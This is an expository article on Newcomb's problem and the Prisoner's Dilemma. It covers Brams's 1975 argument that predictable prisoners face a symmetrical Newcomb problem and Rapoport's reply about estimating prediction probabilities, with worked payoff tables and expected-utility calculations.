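# Rapoport's 1975 reply to Brams on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

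## The two problems and the conflict between two principles of choice

Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are puzzles in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. In each, two rules that normally agree give opposite advice, a conflict that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in print in 1969. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, the political scientist Steven Brams (1975) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs of a symmetrical Newcomb's problem, and that players who can predict each other's choices have a way out of it. Anatol Rapoport's seven-page reply, *Comment on Brams's Discussion of Newcomb's Paradox* (1975), appeared in the same issue of the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Rapoport worked in the psychology department of the University of Toronto and had long studied the Prisoner's Dilemma.

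### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore radiation laboratory in California, thought up Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick discussed it in his doctoral dissertation and then in his 1969 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

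In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record of foreseeing what people do in this situation decides what goes in the opaque box. In Nozick's account in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, the text of his later Tanner lectures, the predictor first predicts your choice, then puts the million in the opaque box if he expects you to one-box or leaves the box empty if he expects you to two-box, and you choose after that. You know these rules, and the predictor knows that you know them.

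Nozick added some details to the problem in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, when Gardner (1974) gave him his Scientific American column for a month. If the predictor expects you to choose by some random event, he leaves the opaque box empty, so a coin toss will not help you. You can think of the predictor as a god, or as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain and is testing a theory of human psychology.

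You can walk away with one of four sums:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each column is a possible state of the world that is already true or false when you choose. In both columns, the lower figure is larger by $1,000. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, because it is better in every possible state. The principle of dominance is that you should choose such an act whenever you have one. It is attractive here because you don't have to know which state you are in. Nozick asked his readers to suppose that the far side of the opaque box is transparent, and that somebody has been staring into it for a week before you choose. Whatever that person sees, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one.

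### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker named the game and added the prison sentences to make it easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

In the version told by the philosopher Philip Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, a district attorney holds two suspects and lacks the evidence to convict them. She interviews them separately and offers each the same deal. If you confess and your partner refuses, you go free and he serves the full term. If both of you confess, each serves three-quarters of it. If both refuse, each serves a quarter on some lesser charge. To confess is to defect against your partner, and to refuse is to cooperate with him. With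 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst, and your own payoff first in each cell, the table is this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four payoffs have standard names. Temptation (T) is the 4 a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. Reward (R) is the 3 each player gets when both cooperate, and punishment (P) is the 2 each gets when both defect. The sucker's payoff (S) is the 1 a player gets by cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S for both players is a Prisoner's Dilemma, regardless of the story used to present it.

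In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating because it gives you more whatever your partner does. If he cooperates, you get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. You can work this out without knowing his payoffs. He can do the same, so two players who follow dominance get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Pettit argues that letting them talk first would not change this. Each could promise to cooperate but would then do better by breaking the promise, unless keeping promises matters to him, in which case the table misstated his payoffs.

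### What the probabilities add

Dominance takes no account of how likely each column is, and in Newcomb's problem you know a good deal about that. If you two-box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it. The rule that uses this knowledge is to maximise conditional expected utility: take the value of each outcome an act might have, weight it by the probability of that outcome given that you choose the act, and add up. In symbols, for an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ,

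EU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ),

where u is the value of an outcome to you and the upright bar means "given". Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work the sum for a predictor who is right nine times in ten whichever act you choose, counting each dollar as equally valuable:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

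One-boxing wins by a wide margin.

The words "whichever act you choose" matter because, as Schmidtz and Wright note, following the philosopher Isaac Levi, a predictor described as right nine times in ten might only be one whose predictions come true nine times in ten. That is different from the probability of a correct prediction given the player's act. Suppose the predictor expects 90 of 100 players to two-box, and 81 do, and expects the other 10 to one-box, and 9 do. Nine-tenths of each kind of prediction come true, but 18 people have one-boxed and only 9 of them found the million, so the chance of a full box given that you one-box is a half. The $900,000 figure depends on the probability of the prediction given the act, which is how most writers on the problem have understood the predictor's accuracy.

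The visible $1,000 has little effect on the calculation. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxing has the higher expected utility as long as the visible box holds less than $800,000. Nozick made the same calculation for a predictor who is right 99 times in 100 and got $980,000. He thought that few one-boxers would be comfortable giving up a visible $900,000, and that few two-boxers would still follow dominance if the visible box held only one dollar. If these guesses about people's reactions are right, hardly anyone trusts either argument completely.

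### Dependence without influence

Dominance reasoning sometimes goes badly wrong. Suppose you enjoy smoking, and you draw a table with one column for getting lung cancer and one for not getting it. Smoking comes out ahead in both columns, because you would rather have the pleasure whether or not you get cancer. This doesn't justify smoking, because smoking causes cancer and so makes the bad column more likely. But the statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a gene might produce both the habit and the disease. If he had been right, quitting would have protected nobody and the dominance reasoning would have been sound, even though the statistics linking smoking to cancer could have been the same.

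A state of the world can depend on your act in two ways. It depends probabilistically if its probability given one act differs from its probability given another. It depends causally if the act helps to bring it about or prevent it. The two kinds of dependence usually occur together, which is why conditional probabilities are such a useful guide to action. In Newcomb's problem, however, the contents of the opaque box depend on your choice only probabilistically. A one-boxer is far more likely than a two-boxer to find the million, but your choice cannot affect a prediction that the predictor has already made.

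Nozick considered reconciling the two principles by using dominance when the states are probabilistically independent of one's acts, and maximising conditional expected utility otherwise. Following this rule means one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He rejected it because of cases such as this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a painful inherited disease, and the gene he carried for it also disposes people to scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball. Going to graduate school would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die of the disease, while playing baseball would be evidence that T was his father. Nozick called the reasoning that he should therefore play baseball to live longer "perfectly wild". The choice of career affects only the man's estimate of who his father was.

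Nozick's own rule was that you should set dominance aside only when your act influences which state obtains. It favours taking both boxes. Let q be the probability you give, before choosing, to the million being in the opaque box. Your choice can't move the money, so q is the right weight for both acts. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already built a general theory that instead weights outcomes by their probability given the act. Philosophers now call that approach evidential decision theory. Its rival, causal decision theory, came after Nozick's essay and uses a probability that reflects only the act's influence.

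Many of Gardner's readers defended one-boxing by pointing out that the predictor will have foreseen the conviction of anyone persuaded by the dominance argument, so that person will get only $1,000. Nozick answered that two-boxers already expect the opaque box to be empty and still think it better to take the extra $1,000 than to leave it. One correspondent, the economist William Bamberger, argued that one-boxers mistakenly compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a single person would get by each choice. Nozick replied that this only restates the question of what probabilities that person should use.

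He was also careful about how much the inherited disease case could prove. You can't settle a hard case just by finding a similar easy one, because whatever makes the first case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel has to explain why the choice of boxes feels less clear than the choice of career, without giving a reason to decide them differently. Schmidtz and Wright think the difficulty lies in what a player knows about the mechanism. In their view, a player who is sure that the choice has no bearing on the opaque box should take both boxes. But they think a player has reason to take one if all he knows is that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, and he can't rule out some influence he doesn't understand. This is sensible advice for a real player, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement for anyone who accepts the story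 as told, in which the prediction has already been made.

Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students before he published it in 1969. He wrote that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, with many "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Of the first 148 of Gardner's readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation was possible.

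### Two prisoners who are alike

Nozick's 1969 essay was also the first to link Newcomb's problem to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nozick imagined the dilemma played by two brothers whose behaviour in such games depends on a gene. Neither brother's choice affects the other's, but if the first brother defects, that is strong evidence that both carry the gene for the dominant act, and so evidence that the second will defect too. Nozick noted that the evidence about the second brother is a little weaker because it depends on two uncertain inferences, one from the first brother's act to the gene and another from the gene to the second brother's act.

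If there is a nine in ten chance that your brother does what you do, whichever you do, and the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 are amounts rather than rankings, cooperating has a conditional expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and defecting has 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. Dominance still favours defecting, which yields one unit more whatever your brother does. The two principles conflict here as they do in Newcomb's problem, with your brother in place of the predictor.

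The argument for cooperating requires only that your partner be enough like you for your choice to be good evidence of his. It doesn't depend on a gene or on the two of you being related. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers the extreme case of an exact replica, who must do whatever you do. Only two outcomes are then possible, 3 each or 2 each, and it seems plain that you should cooperate. Someone who accepts causal independence will answer that you still can't affect what the replica does, and that you do better by defecting whatever the replica chooses.

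The players must also be alike in the right way for the two principles to conflict. Nozick later pointed out that conditional expected utility favours defecting if you expect the other player to do the opposite of what you do, or if his choice is independent of yours and you think he is unlikely to cooperate. Schmidtz and Wright add that when the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating in one round may induce your partner to cooperate in a later one. Both principles can take account of this ordinary influence. In a single round between people who merely think alike, Nozick's 1969 rule leads to defection for the same reason that it leads to taking both boxes. In the later lectures he called the two problems parallel but left open whether they are identical in every essential respect.

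## Brams's case that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a symmetrical Newcomb problem

Brams first redrew the table for Newcomb's problem so that two-boxing no longer dominates one-boxing. He then gave the predictor payoffs that mirror the player's, which turns the problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Finally, he supposed that prisoners can predict each other's choices as Newcomb's predictor does, and concluded that they have reason to cooperate if their predictions are accurate enough.

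### Ferejohn's table

Brams credited the redrawn table to the political scientist John Ferejohn. The columns of a decision table divide up the ways the world might be, and this division is the table's partition of states. In the usual table for Newcomb's problem, the columns are the two things the predictor might have expected. Ferejohn's columns are the prediction's being correct and its being incorrect:

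| | Predictor correct | Predictor incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The sums are the same as before, but the two in the bottom row have changed places. One-boxing is now better by $999,000 in the left column and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 in the right, so neither act dominates. The choice depends on how likely the columns are. Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever act you choose, and count each dollar as equally valuable:

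- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility if p × $2,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, which means that p, the probability of a correct prediction, must be above 0.5005. This prediction threshold is only slightly higher than the 0.5 probability of guessing correctly by tossing a coin.

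The threshold is higher for someone who values each further dollar less. Suppose they value $1,000 at 3, $1,000,000 at 6, and an empty box at 0, and another $1,000 on top of a million makes no noticeable difference to them. One-boxing is then worth 6p and two-boxing about 3p + 6(1 − p), so one-boxing is better if p is above two-thirds, which a predictor with an excellent record would still easily exceed.

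Ferejohn's table doesn't change the conditional expected utility of either act, because each payoff keeps the probability it had in the old table. Its appeal is that each column has the same probability whichever act you choose. In the old table, the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing is p if you one-box and 1 − p if you two-box. Schmidtz and Wright say that before trusting dominance, you should look for a partition in which one act dominates and the probability of each column doesn't depend on what you do. If "depend" means probabilistic dependence, the old table fails this test, and Ferejohn's fails because it has no dominant act. On this reading, dominance doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, so it doesn't conflict with maximizing expected utility.

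### From predictor to fellow prisoner

Only the player has anything at stake in Newcomb's problem. The player's four possible sums come in the same order as a prisoner's payoffs. Two-boxing when the predictor expected one-boxing brings $1,001,000, which corresponds to the temptation T. The reward R is the $1,000,000, the punishment P is the $1,000, and the sucker's payoff S is the empty box. Brams "symmetricized" this payoff structure by applying it to both sides. If filling the opaque box counts as cooperating and leaving it empty counts as defecting, the result with Newcomb's own sums is this, with your payoff first:

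| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| You defect | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is related to the other as the player in Newcomb's problem is to the predictor. Newcomb's predictor acts first, while the Prisoner's Dilemma has no fixed order of play. But the order doesn't matter, because neither prisoner knows the other's choice when making his own, and the payoffs are the same whoever goes first. Each can therefore suppose that the other has already given his answer to the district attorney.

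### The leader's threshold

The symmetrical table leaves out the predictor's skill, which Brams put back by treating one prisoner as a leader and the other as a follower. The follower predicts the leader's choice and acts accordingly, cooperating if he expects cooperation and defecting if he expects defection. The leader knows this, and he knows the probability p that the follower predicts correctly. With Ferejohn's columns, the leader's payoffs are:

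| | Follower correct | Follower incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader cooperates | R | S |
| Leader defects | P | T |

Cooperating is worth pR + (1 − p)S to the leader, and defecting is worth pP + (1 − p)T. Cooperating is therefore better if p(R − P) is greater than (1 − p)(T − S), which gives the condition

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

If the follower is wrong, the leader gets T − S more by defecting than by cooperating. If the follower is right, the leader gets R − P more by cooperating than by defecting. T − S is always larger than R − P, because T is greater than R and S is less than P. So the threshold is always above a half, and a follower who merely guesses never gives the leader a reason to cooperate.

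With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or three-quarters, at which both acts have an expected payoff of 2.5. Nozick's brothers are above it if they choose alike nine times in ten. But if the temptation were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to nine-tenths and the same brothers would have no reason to prefer either act. The threshold depends on how far apart the payoffs are, even though their ranking alone makes a game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Newcomb's original problem, the threshold is $1,001,000 / $2,000,000, or 0.5005.

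Brams assumed that both players are predictable, and he thought this assumption relevant to arms races and the tragedy of the commons. In an arms race, each of two states would rather arm whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming. In Brams's model, a state has reason not to arm if its rival predicts its decisions well and will respond in kind, so it can gain from being predictable.

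The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the tragedy of the commons as the usual example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each farmer would rather graze his cow on the common than on his own poor field, but the common is ruined if too many do so. Prediction is harder to rely on here than between two prisoners, because one farmer's restraint helps little unless enough others foresee it and do the same.

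### Agreement with Howard's metagames

Brams presented his result as consistent with metagame theory, an approach to such conflicts that the game theorist Nigel Howard had developed. A metagame is a game built on another game, in which a player's strategies are responses to the strategies of the other player. In the simplest metagame on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the follower picks a policy for responding to the leader. He has four: always cooperate, match the leader, do the opposite, or always defect. With the leader's payoff first, the table is this:

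| | Always cooperate | Match | Do the opposite | Always defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Leader defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting no longer dominates for the leader, who gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting if the follower matches his choice. But the follower has no good reason to match, because always defecting gives him 4 instead of 3 if the leader cooperates and the same 2 if the leader defects. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, adding conditional strategies can create a new dilemma, as it does here.

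Howard therefore added another level, in which the leader chooses a response to each of the follower's four policies, which gives the leader sixteen strategies. One of these, cooperating if the follower's policy is to match and defecting against the other three, is the leader's best reply to every policy. Against it, the follower gets 3 by matching, 2 by always defecting, and 1 by always cooperating or by doing the opposite. So he matches, both cooperate, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

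Mutual defection remains an equilibrium of this larger game, which also has two equilibria that lead to cooperation. In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Howard called his solution "descriptive, not normative". It shows that cooperation can be stable among players who respond to each other in this way, but does not establish whether a rational prisoner ought to cooperate.

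The follower in Brams's model uses the matching policy, and the leader cooperates because he expects this. Howard's players know the strategies they respond to, which corresponds to p = 1. Brams replaced this knowledge with a probability of correct prediction and gave a threshold below which the leader should stop cooperating. He also wanted to justify the leader's cooperation by ordinary rational choice, which Howard's equilibrium by itself doesn't do.

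### Does dominance disappear?

A causal reasoner will object that the columns of Ferejohn's table, which represent whether the predictor is right or wrong, are not settled when you choose. The opaque box is already full or empty, and your choice then makes the prediction right or wrong. If the box is full, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 and makes the predictor right, while two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and makes him wrong. If it is empty, one-boxing gets you nothing and makes him wrong, while two-boxing gets you $1,000 and makes him right. The two outcomes you are choosing between therefore lie on a diagonal of the table, and on both diagonals two-boxing gives you $1,000 more.

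A causal reasoner can also use Ferejohn's table to argue for two-boxing. Let q be your probability, before choosing, that the box is full. The prediction is then correct with probability q if you one-box and 1 − q if you two-box. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000 + q × $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. Nozick's rule gives the same result with the original table. The two sides can therefore use the same table and still disagree about whether its columns should have the same probability in both rows.

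You can remove dominance from almost any choice by redefining the columns of its payoff table. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery that has already been drawn, and somebody offers you a free dollar. Taking the dollar is better whether or not your ticket has won. But let one column stand for "the ticket won and I refuse the dollar, or it lost and I accept", and the other for the remaining combinations. Refusing is better in the first column and accepting is better in the second, so neither act dominates, though you should still take the dollar. Conditional expected utility gives the right answer here because the probability of each column changes with your act. The example shows only that finding no dominant act in one table doesn't prove much.

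Redrawing a table can still be justified. Schmidtz and Wright consider a smoker who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer or whether a gene causes both smoking and cancer. They replace the columns "gets cancer" and "doesn't get cancer" with "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking doesn't cause cancer". Smoking no longer dominates, because it is better if it is harmless but far worse if it causes cancer. The new table is an improvement because nobody's decision to smoke affects whether smoking in general causes cancer.

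The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar correction to the tragedy of the commons. If the columns are "more than n people cooperate" and "n or fewer cooperate", your own choice counts towards the total and can change which column you are in. The entry replaces them with columns for what the others do, which don't depend causally on your act. Dominance fails here too, because defecting isn't better when exactly n others cooperate. In that case, your cooperation secures the benefit for everyone.

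Ferejohn's repartition goes the other way, replacing columns that your act can't affect with columns that it can. Schmidtz and Wright draw the corresponding table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with columns for your partner playing like you and unlike you. They call this table "somehow a mistake" if the two choices are causally independent, because it conceals a dominant act. They are right if dominance depends on causal independence. Brams's first step will therefore satisfy people who already decide by conditional expected utility, but it gives two-boxers no new reason to change their minds.

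### The follower's reason to defect

Even if the leader reasons as Brams wants, the follower has a reason to defect. Defecting dominates cooperating for him, as it does for any prisoner, so he doesn't need to predict the leader's choice.

When the leader cooperates, the follower gains from his own mistakes. If the follower predicts correctly nine times in ten, the leader's expected payoff is 2.8, but the follower's is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1, because he gets the temptation payoff whenever he wrongly expects defection. A follower who notices this will want to defect on purpose, and a leader who expects this has no reason to cooperate.

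Newcomb's predictor has no such temptation, since he has no stake in the money and the story fixes how he fills the box. The symmetrical payoffs that turn Newcomb's problem into a Prisoner's Dilemma give him that temptation and remove the follower's reason to act on his prediction.

Brams later excluded the Prisoner's Dilemma from a model of this kind for the same reason. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, study games in which one player predicts the other's choice and acts on the prediction, and they require that the predictor have no dominant act. They find eight games with two acts for each player in which good enough predictions lead to a cooperative outcome that is not an equilibrium. In three of the eight, the player whose choice is predicted has the payoffs of a prisoner, and the threshold is again three-quarters. One of these differs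 from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in how the follower ranks two outcomes:

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader cooperates | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Leader defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This follower would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him, so he has a reason to predict the leader's choice and match it. Brams and Kilgour use one of these three games to model the conflict between Iran and Israel over Iran's nuclear programme in 2015. They assume that the leader maximises expected payoff even when another act dominates, so a causal reasoner can still object to the leader's half of the argument. They also note that other models with prediction probabilities do offer an escape when the predictor has a dominant act, citing a 1979 arms-race model by Brams, Davis and Straffin.

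A defender of the 1975 argument could reply that the follower is predictable too, but this reply works only if both prisoners reason like one-boxers, in which case neither is a follower in Brams's sense. If the follower treats his own choice as evidence of the leader's, cooperating has the higher conditional expected utility for him above the same threshold, but he is no longer acting on a prediction. If he is instead already 90 per cent sure that the leader will cooperate, and his own choice gives him no further evidence, cooperating is worth 2.8 to him and defecting is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8.

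The follower's incentive also makes it hard to treat p as a fixed number. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, objects that Brams takes the probability of correct prediction as given from outside the game, and that this is generally inconsistent with the game's equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in equilibrium. A follower who always defects acts like a correct predictor if the leader defects and like an incorrect one if the leader cooperates. The probability of a match is therefore 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so no single p covers both. With those probabilities, the leader gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.

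## Rapoport's objections and what is on record of them

Rapoport's comment directly follows Brams's article, on pages 613 to 619. This account of it is second-hand, based on two short reports by later authors. According to one, in a 1992 doctoral thesis on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Brams concluded that a prisoner should cooperate only if a correct prediction is probable enough, and this led Rapoport to comment on how hard it is to evaluate Bayesian probabilities. These are degrees of belief that a person revises as evidence comes in.

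The other report is a footnote by Weber, who cites a 1975 work by Rapoport, evidently the comment on Brams. Weber credits Rapoport with using an argument about revising beliefs to show the problem with treating the probability of a correct prediction as given from outside. Neither author gives the steps of Rapoport's argument, so the examples below come from other writers.

### Where a prisoner would get the probability

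Brams's leader has to compare p, the probability that the follower predicts him correctly, with a threshold he can calculate from the payoff table, but p itself isn't in the table.

The thesis develops this difficulty by comparing the prisoner with Newcomb's player. Newcomb's player knows of a long run of predictions and can count how many were right. A prisoner in a one-off game has no earlier choices to count and can't ask his partner what he is thinking, so he has to guess. Some philosophers doubt that even a long record helps. According to Weber, George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that no amount of such evidence should raise the player's confidence in the predictor.

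A prisoner could guess p using the principle of insufficient reason, which treats two possibilities as equally likely if nothing is known to favour either. This sets p at a half, which is always below the threshold, so the prisoner defects.

The thesis argues against using the rule here because it applies only if you have no reason to expect or prefer one alternative, and a prisoner certainly prefers some outcomes to others. This objection is weak because wanting an outcome is no reason to think it likely. Its author also suggests that prisoners might expect to make the same choice because mutual cooperation and mutual defection stand out in the table, the first as better for both and the second as the equilibrium. Some pairs might think this way, but that doesn't give them a figure for p, and he accepts that they have no reliable way to find one.

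A causal reasoner doesn't have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that causal probabilities favour defecting for isolated prisoners. This is true however likely the partner is to cooperate. Rapoport's objection is therefore a problem for people who accept Brams's way of choosing.

### Levi's cases

Even a good record may not give you the probability you need. In 1975, Levi illustrated his distinction between how often predictions come true and how often the predictor foresees each choice with three imaginary records of Newcomb's predictor, each covering at least a million plays. This is the first:

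| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player took one box | 900,000 | 10 |
| Player took both boxes | 100,000 | 90 |

Nine in ten of each kind of prediction came true: 900,000 out of 1,000,000 and 90 out of 100. But the predictor expected one-boxing in all but 100 plays, so almost everybody found the million, whatever they chose. Of the 900,010 one-boxers, 900,000 found it, a proportion of 0.99999. Of the 100,090 two-boxers, 100,000 found it, a proportion of 0.9991. Counting each dollar as equally valuable, the conditional expected utilities are:

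- One box: (900,000 / 900,010) × $1,000,000 = $999,989
- Both boxes: (100,000 / 100,090) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $1,000,101

Two-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility, by $112. One-boxing has the higher utility only if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001, the ratio of the visible $1,000 to the million. Here it raises that probability by about 0.0009.

In Levi's second record, the predictor is right about 495,045 one-boxers and 495,045 two-boxers, and wrong about 55,005 of each. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, the usual figures for a predictor who is right nine times in ten. In the third record, the predictor nearly always expects two-boxing. He is right about 900,000 two-boxers and wrong about 100,000 one-boxers, and he expects one-boxing only 100 times, of which he is right 90 times. Almost no one gets the million, so two-boxing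 is again worth more, $1,011 compared with $899.

The predictor is right nine times in ten in all three cases. Levi concluded that a player who doesn't know which case he is in can't apply the principle of maximising expected utility.

The thesis replies that Levi's probabilities reverse the order of events. Levi uses the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing given that the player one-boxes. It argues that this would put the prediction after the choice, so the right probability is that of the choice given the prediction, which is nine in ten in all three cases.

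This reply is mistaken, because a conditional probability doesn't have to follow the order of events. A doctor can estimate the probability that a patient caught an infection last week, given today's positive test, without supposing that the test came first. The player wants to know how likely he is to find a given amount in the box if he makes a certain choice, and Levi uses that probability.

Levi's method also matches the winnings in his first case, where the two-boxers took home an average of $1,000,101. The method in the thesis gives $101,000. The weights in the thesis add up to 1 only because both kinds of prediction are equally reliable. If nine in ten predictions of one-boxing came true but only six in ten predictions of two-boxing did, the weights for one-boxing would be 0.9 and 0.4. These add up to 1.3, so they can't be the probabilities of a full and an empty box.

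Levi's own conclusion is a little too strong. A player who thinks Levi's three cases are equally likely can still calculate his expected payoffs. One-boxing is most common in the first case and rarest in the third, so his own choice is also evidence about which case he is in. Allowing for this, his expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. A player who is nearly sure of the first case or the third should take both boxes. To use the predictor's success rate, a player therefore needs an opinion about how often the predictor makes each prediction. The thesis attributes this sort of difficulty with Bayesian probabilities to Rapoport, though Levi's cases were about Newcomb's problem, not the Prisoner's Dilemma.

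The same thing can happen in Brams's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a trusting follower expects every leader to cooperate, and 90 per cent of them do. His predictions are then accurate well above the threshold of three-quarters. But he cooperates whatever the leader does, so a leader gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting.

For the trusting follower, as for one who always defects, no single p applies to both of the leader's acts. Let a be the probability that the follower is right if the leader cooperates, and b the probability that he is right if the leader defects. Cooperating is worth 3a + (1 − a) = 1 + 2a, and defecting is worth 2b + 4(1 − b) = 4 − 2b. Cooperating is therefore better only if a + b is greater than 1.5, and for the trusting follower a is 1 and b is 0. Weber notes that Levi, James Cargile and Ellery Eells gave related arguments that the probability of a correct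 prediction has to depend on the player's choice.

### Collective rationality

In his other writings, Rapoport approached the dilemma by questioning what it means to be rational. In a 1960 passage quoted in Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, he values game theory partly because it leads to "genuine impasses" that force people to look for another way of thinking about conflict. In 1974, he suggested that the concept of rationality might have to be split into individual and collective rationality.

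Individual rationality works well in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses, so no outcome can be worse for both players than another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who follow dominance end up with an outcome that is worse for both of them than if both had cooperated.

Collective rationality means making the choice that would be best if all players in the same position made it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who choose alike get 3 each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect, so a collectively rational player cooperates. In his entry on the game in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Rapoport presents the dilemma as a reason to doubt that the "sure-thing principle", the idea behind dominance, applies everywhere. He also connects collective rationality with Kant's categorical imperative, which he describes as acting as you wish others to act. He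 thought this involved more than altruism, because a strategy's success can depend on how many others adopt it.

The mathematician Morton Davis objected in 1970 that if the prisoners care about their joint outcome, they no longer face a dilemma. If each wants the largest total payoff, cooperating becomes the dominant act. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does, and 4 if neither does, so cooperating adds one whatever the partner does, and neither player has to estimate anything. This doesn't hold for every Prisoner's Dilemma. If the temptation payoff were 10 instead of 4, the totals would be 6, 11 and 4, and each player would want to do the opposite of what the other did.

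The thesis answers Davis with an argument from Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 book about their experiments with the game. Like Pettit, Rapoport and Chammah argue that talking would not be enough, because a pact that nobody can enforce only gives the prisoners a second Prisoner's Dilemma, over whether to keep it. But this doesn't answer Davis's objection, since players who want the largest total, 6, have no reason to break the pact.

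Rapoport could give a better answer, which is that collective rationality doesn't require the players to care about each other. Even a player with no interest in his partner's payoff can compare the 3 he would get if both cooperated with the 2 he would get if both defected. His preferences are still those of a prisoner, so the dilemma remains. But he needs a reason to believe that his partner will choose as he does, because otherwise he may cooperate alone and get 1.

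Rapoport recognised this need in an essay titled *Prisoner's Dilemma*, written in 1984 or later. He said that the prisoners can escape the dilemma by being both trustworthy and trusting. A trustworthy prisoner keeps a pact, and a trusting one assumes that his partner will keep it. Two prisoners who are trustworthy but don't trust each other will both break it "in self defence". If they have both qualities, they don't need a pact. But trust is a belief about the other player, and an isolated prisoner has no better evidence for it than for Brams's p.

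The thesis tried to build this belief into its definition of a collectively rational prisoner. Such a prisoner maximises conditional expected utility, taking the probability that the two choices match to be the probability that his partner is also collectively rational. Two such prisoners cooperate if each is sure that the other is collectively rational, but both defect if each wrongly thinks the other probably isn't.

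The definition oddly implies that a prisoner who is sure his partner isn't collectively rational must expect the partner to do the opposite of whatever he does, although a partner who follows dominance would simply defect. An alternative is to assume that a collectively rational partner chooses as you do and any other partner defects. If r is the probability that your partner is collectively rational, cooperating is worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r and defecting is worth 2. You should then cooperate if r is above a half, which is a lower threshold than three-quarters, but you still have to estimate r. If a collectively rational partner instead cooperates whatever you do, defecting is worth 4r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 2r, which is one more than cooperating at every value of r.

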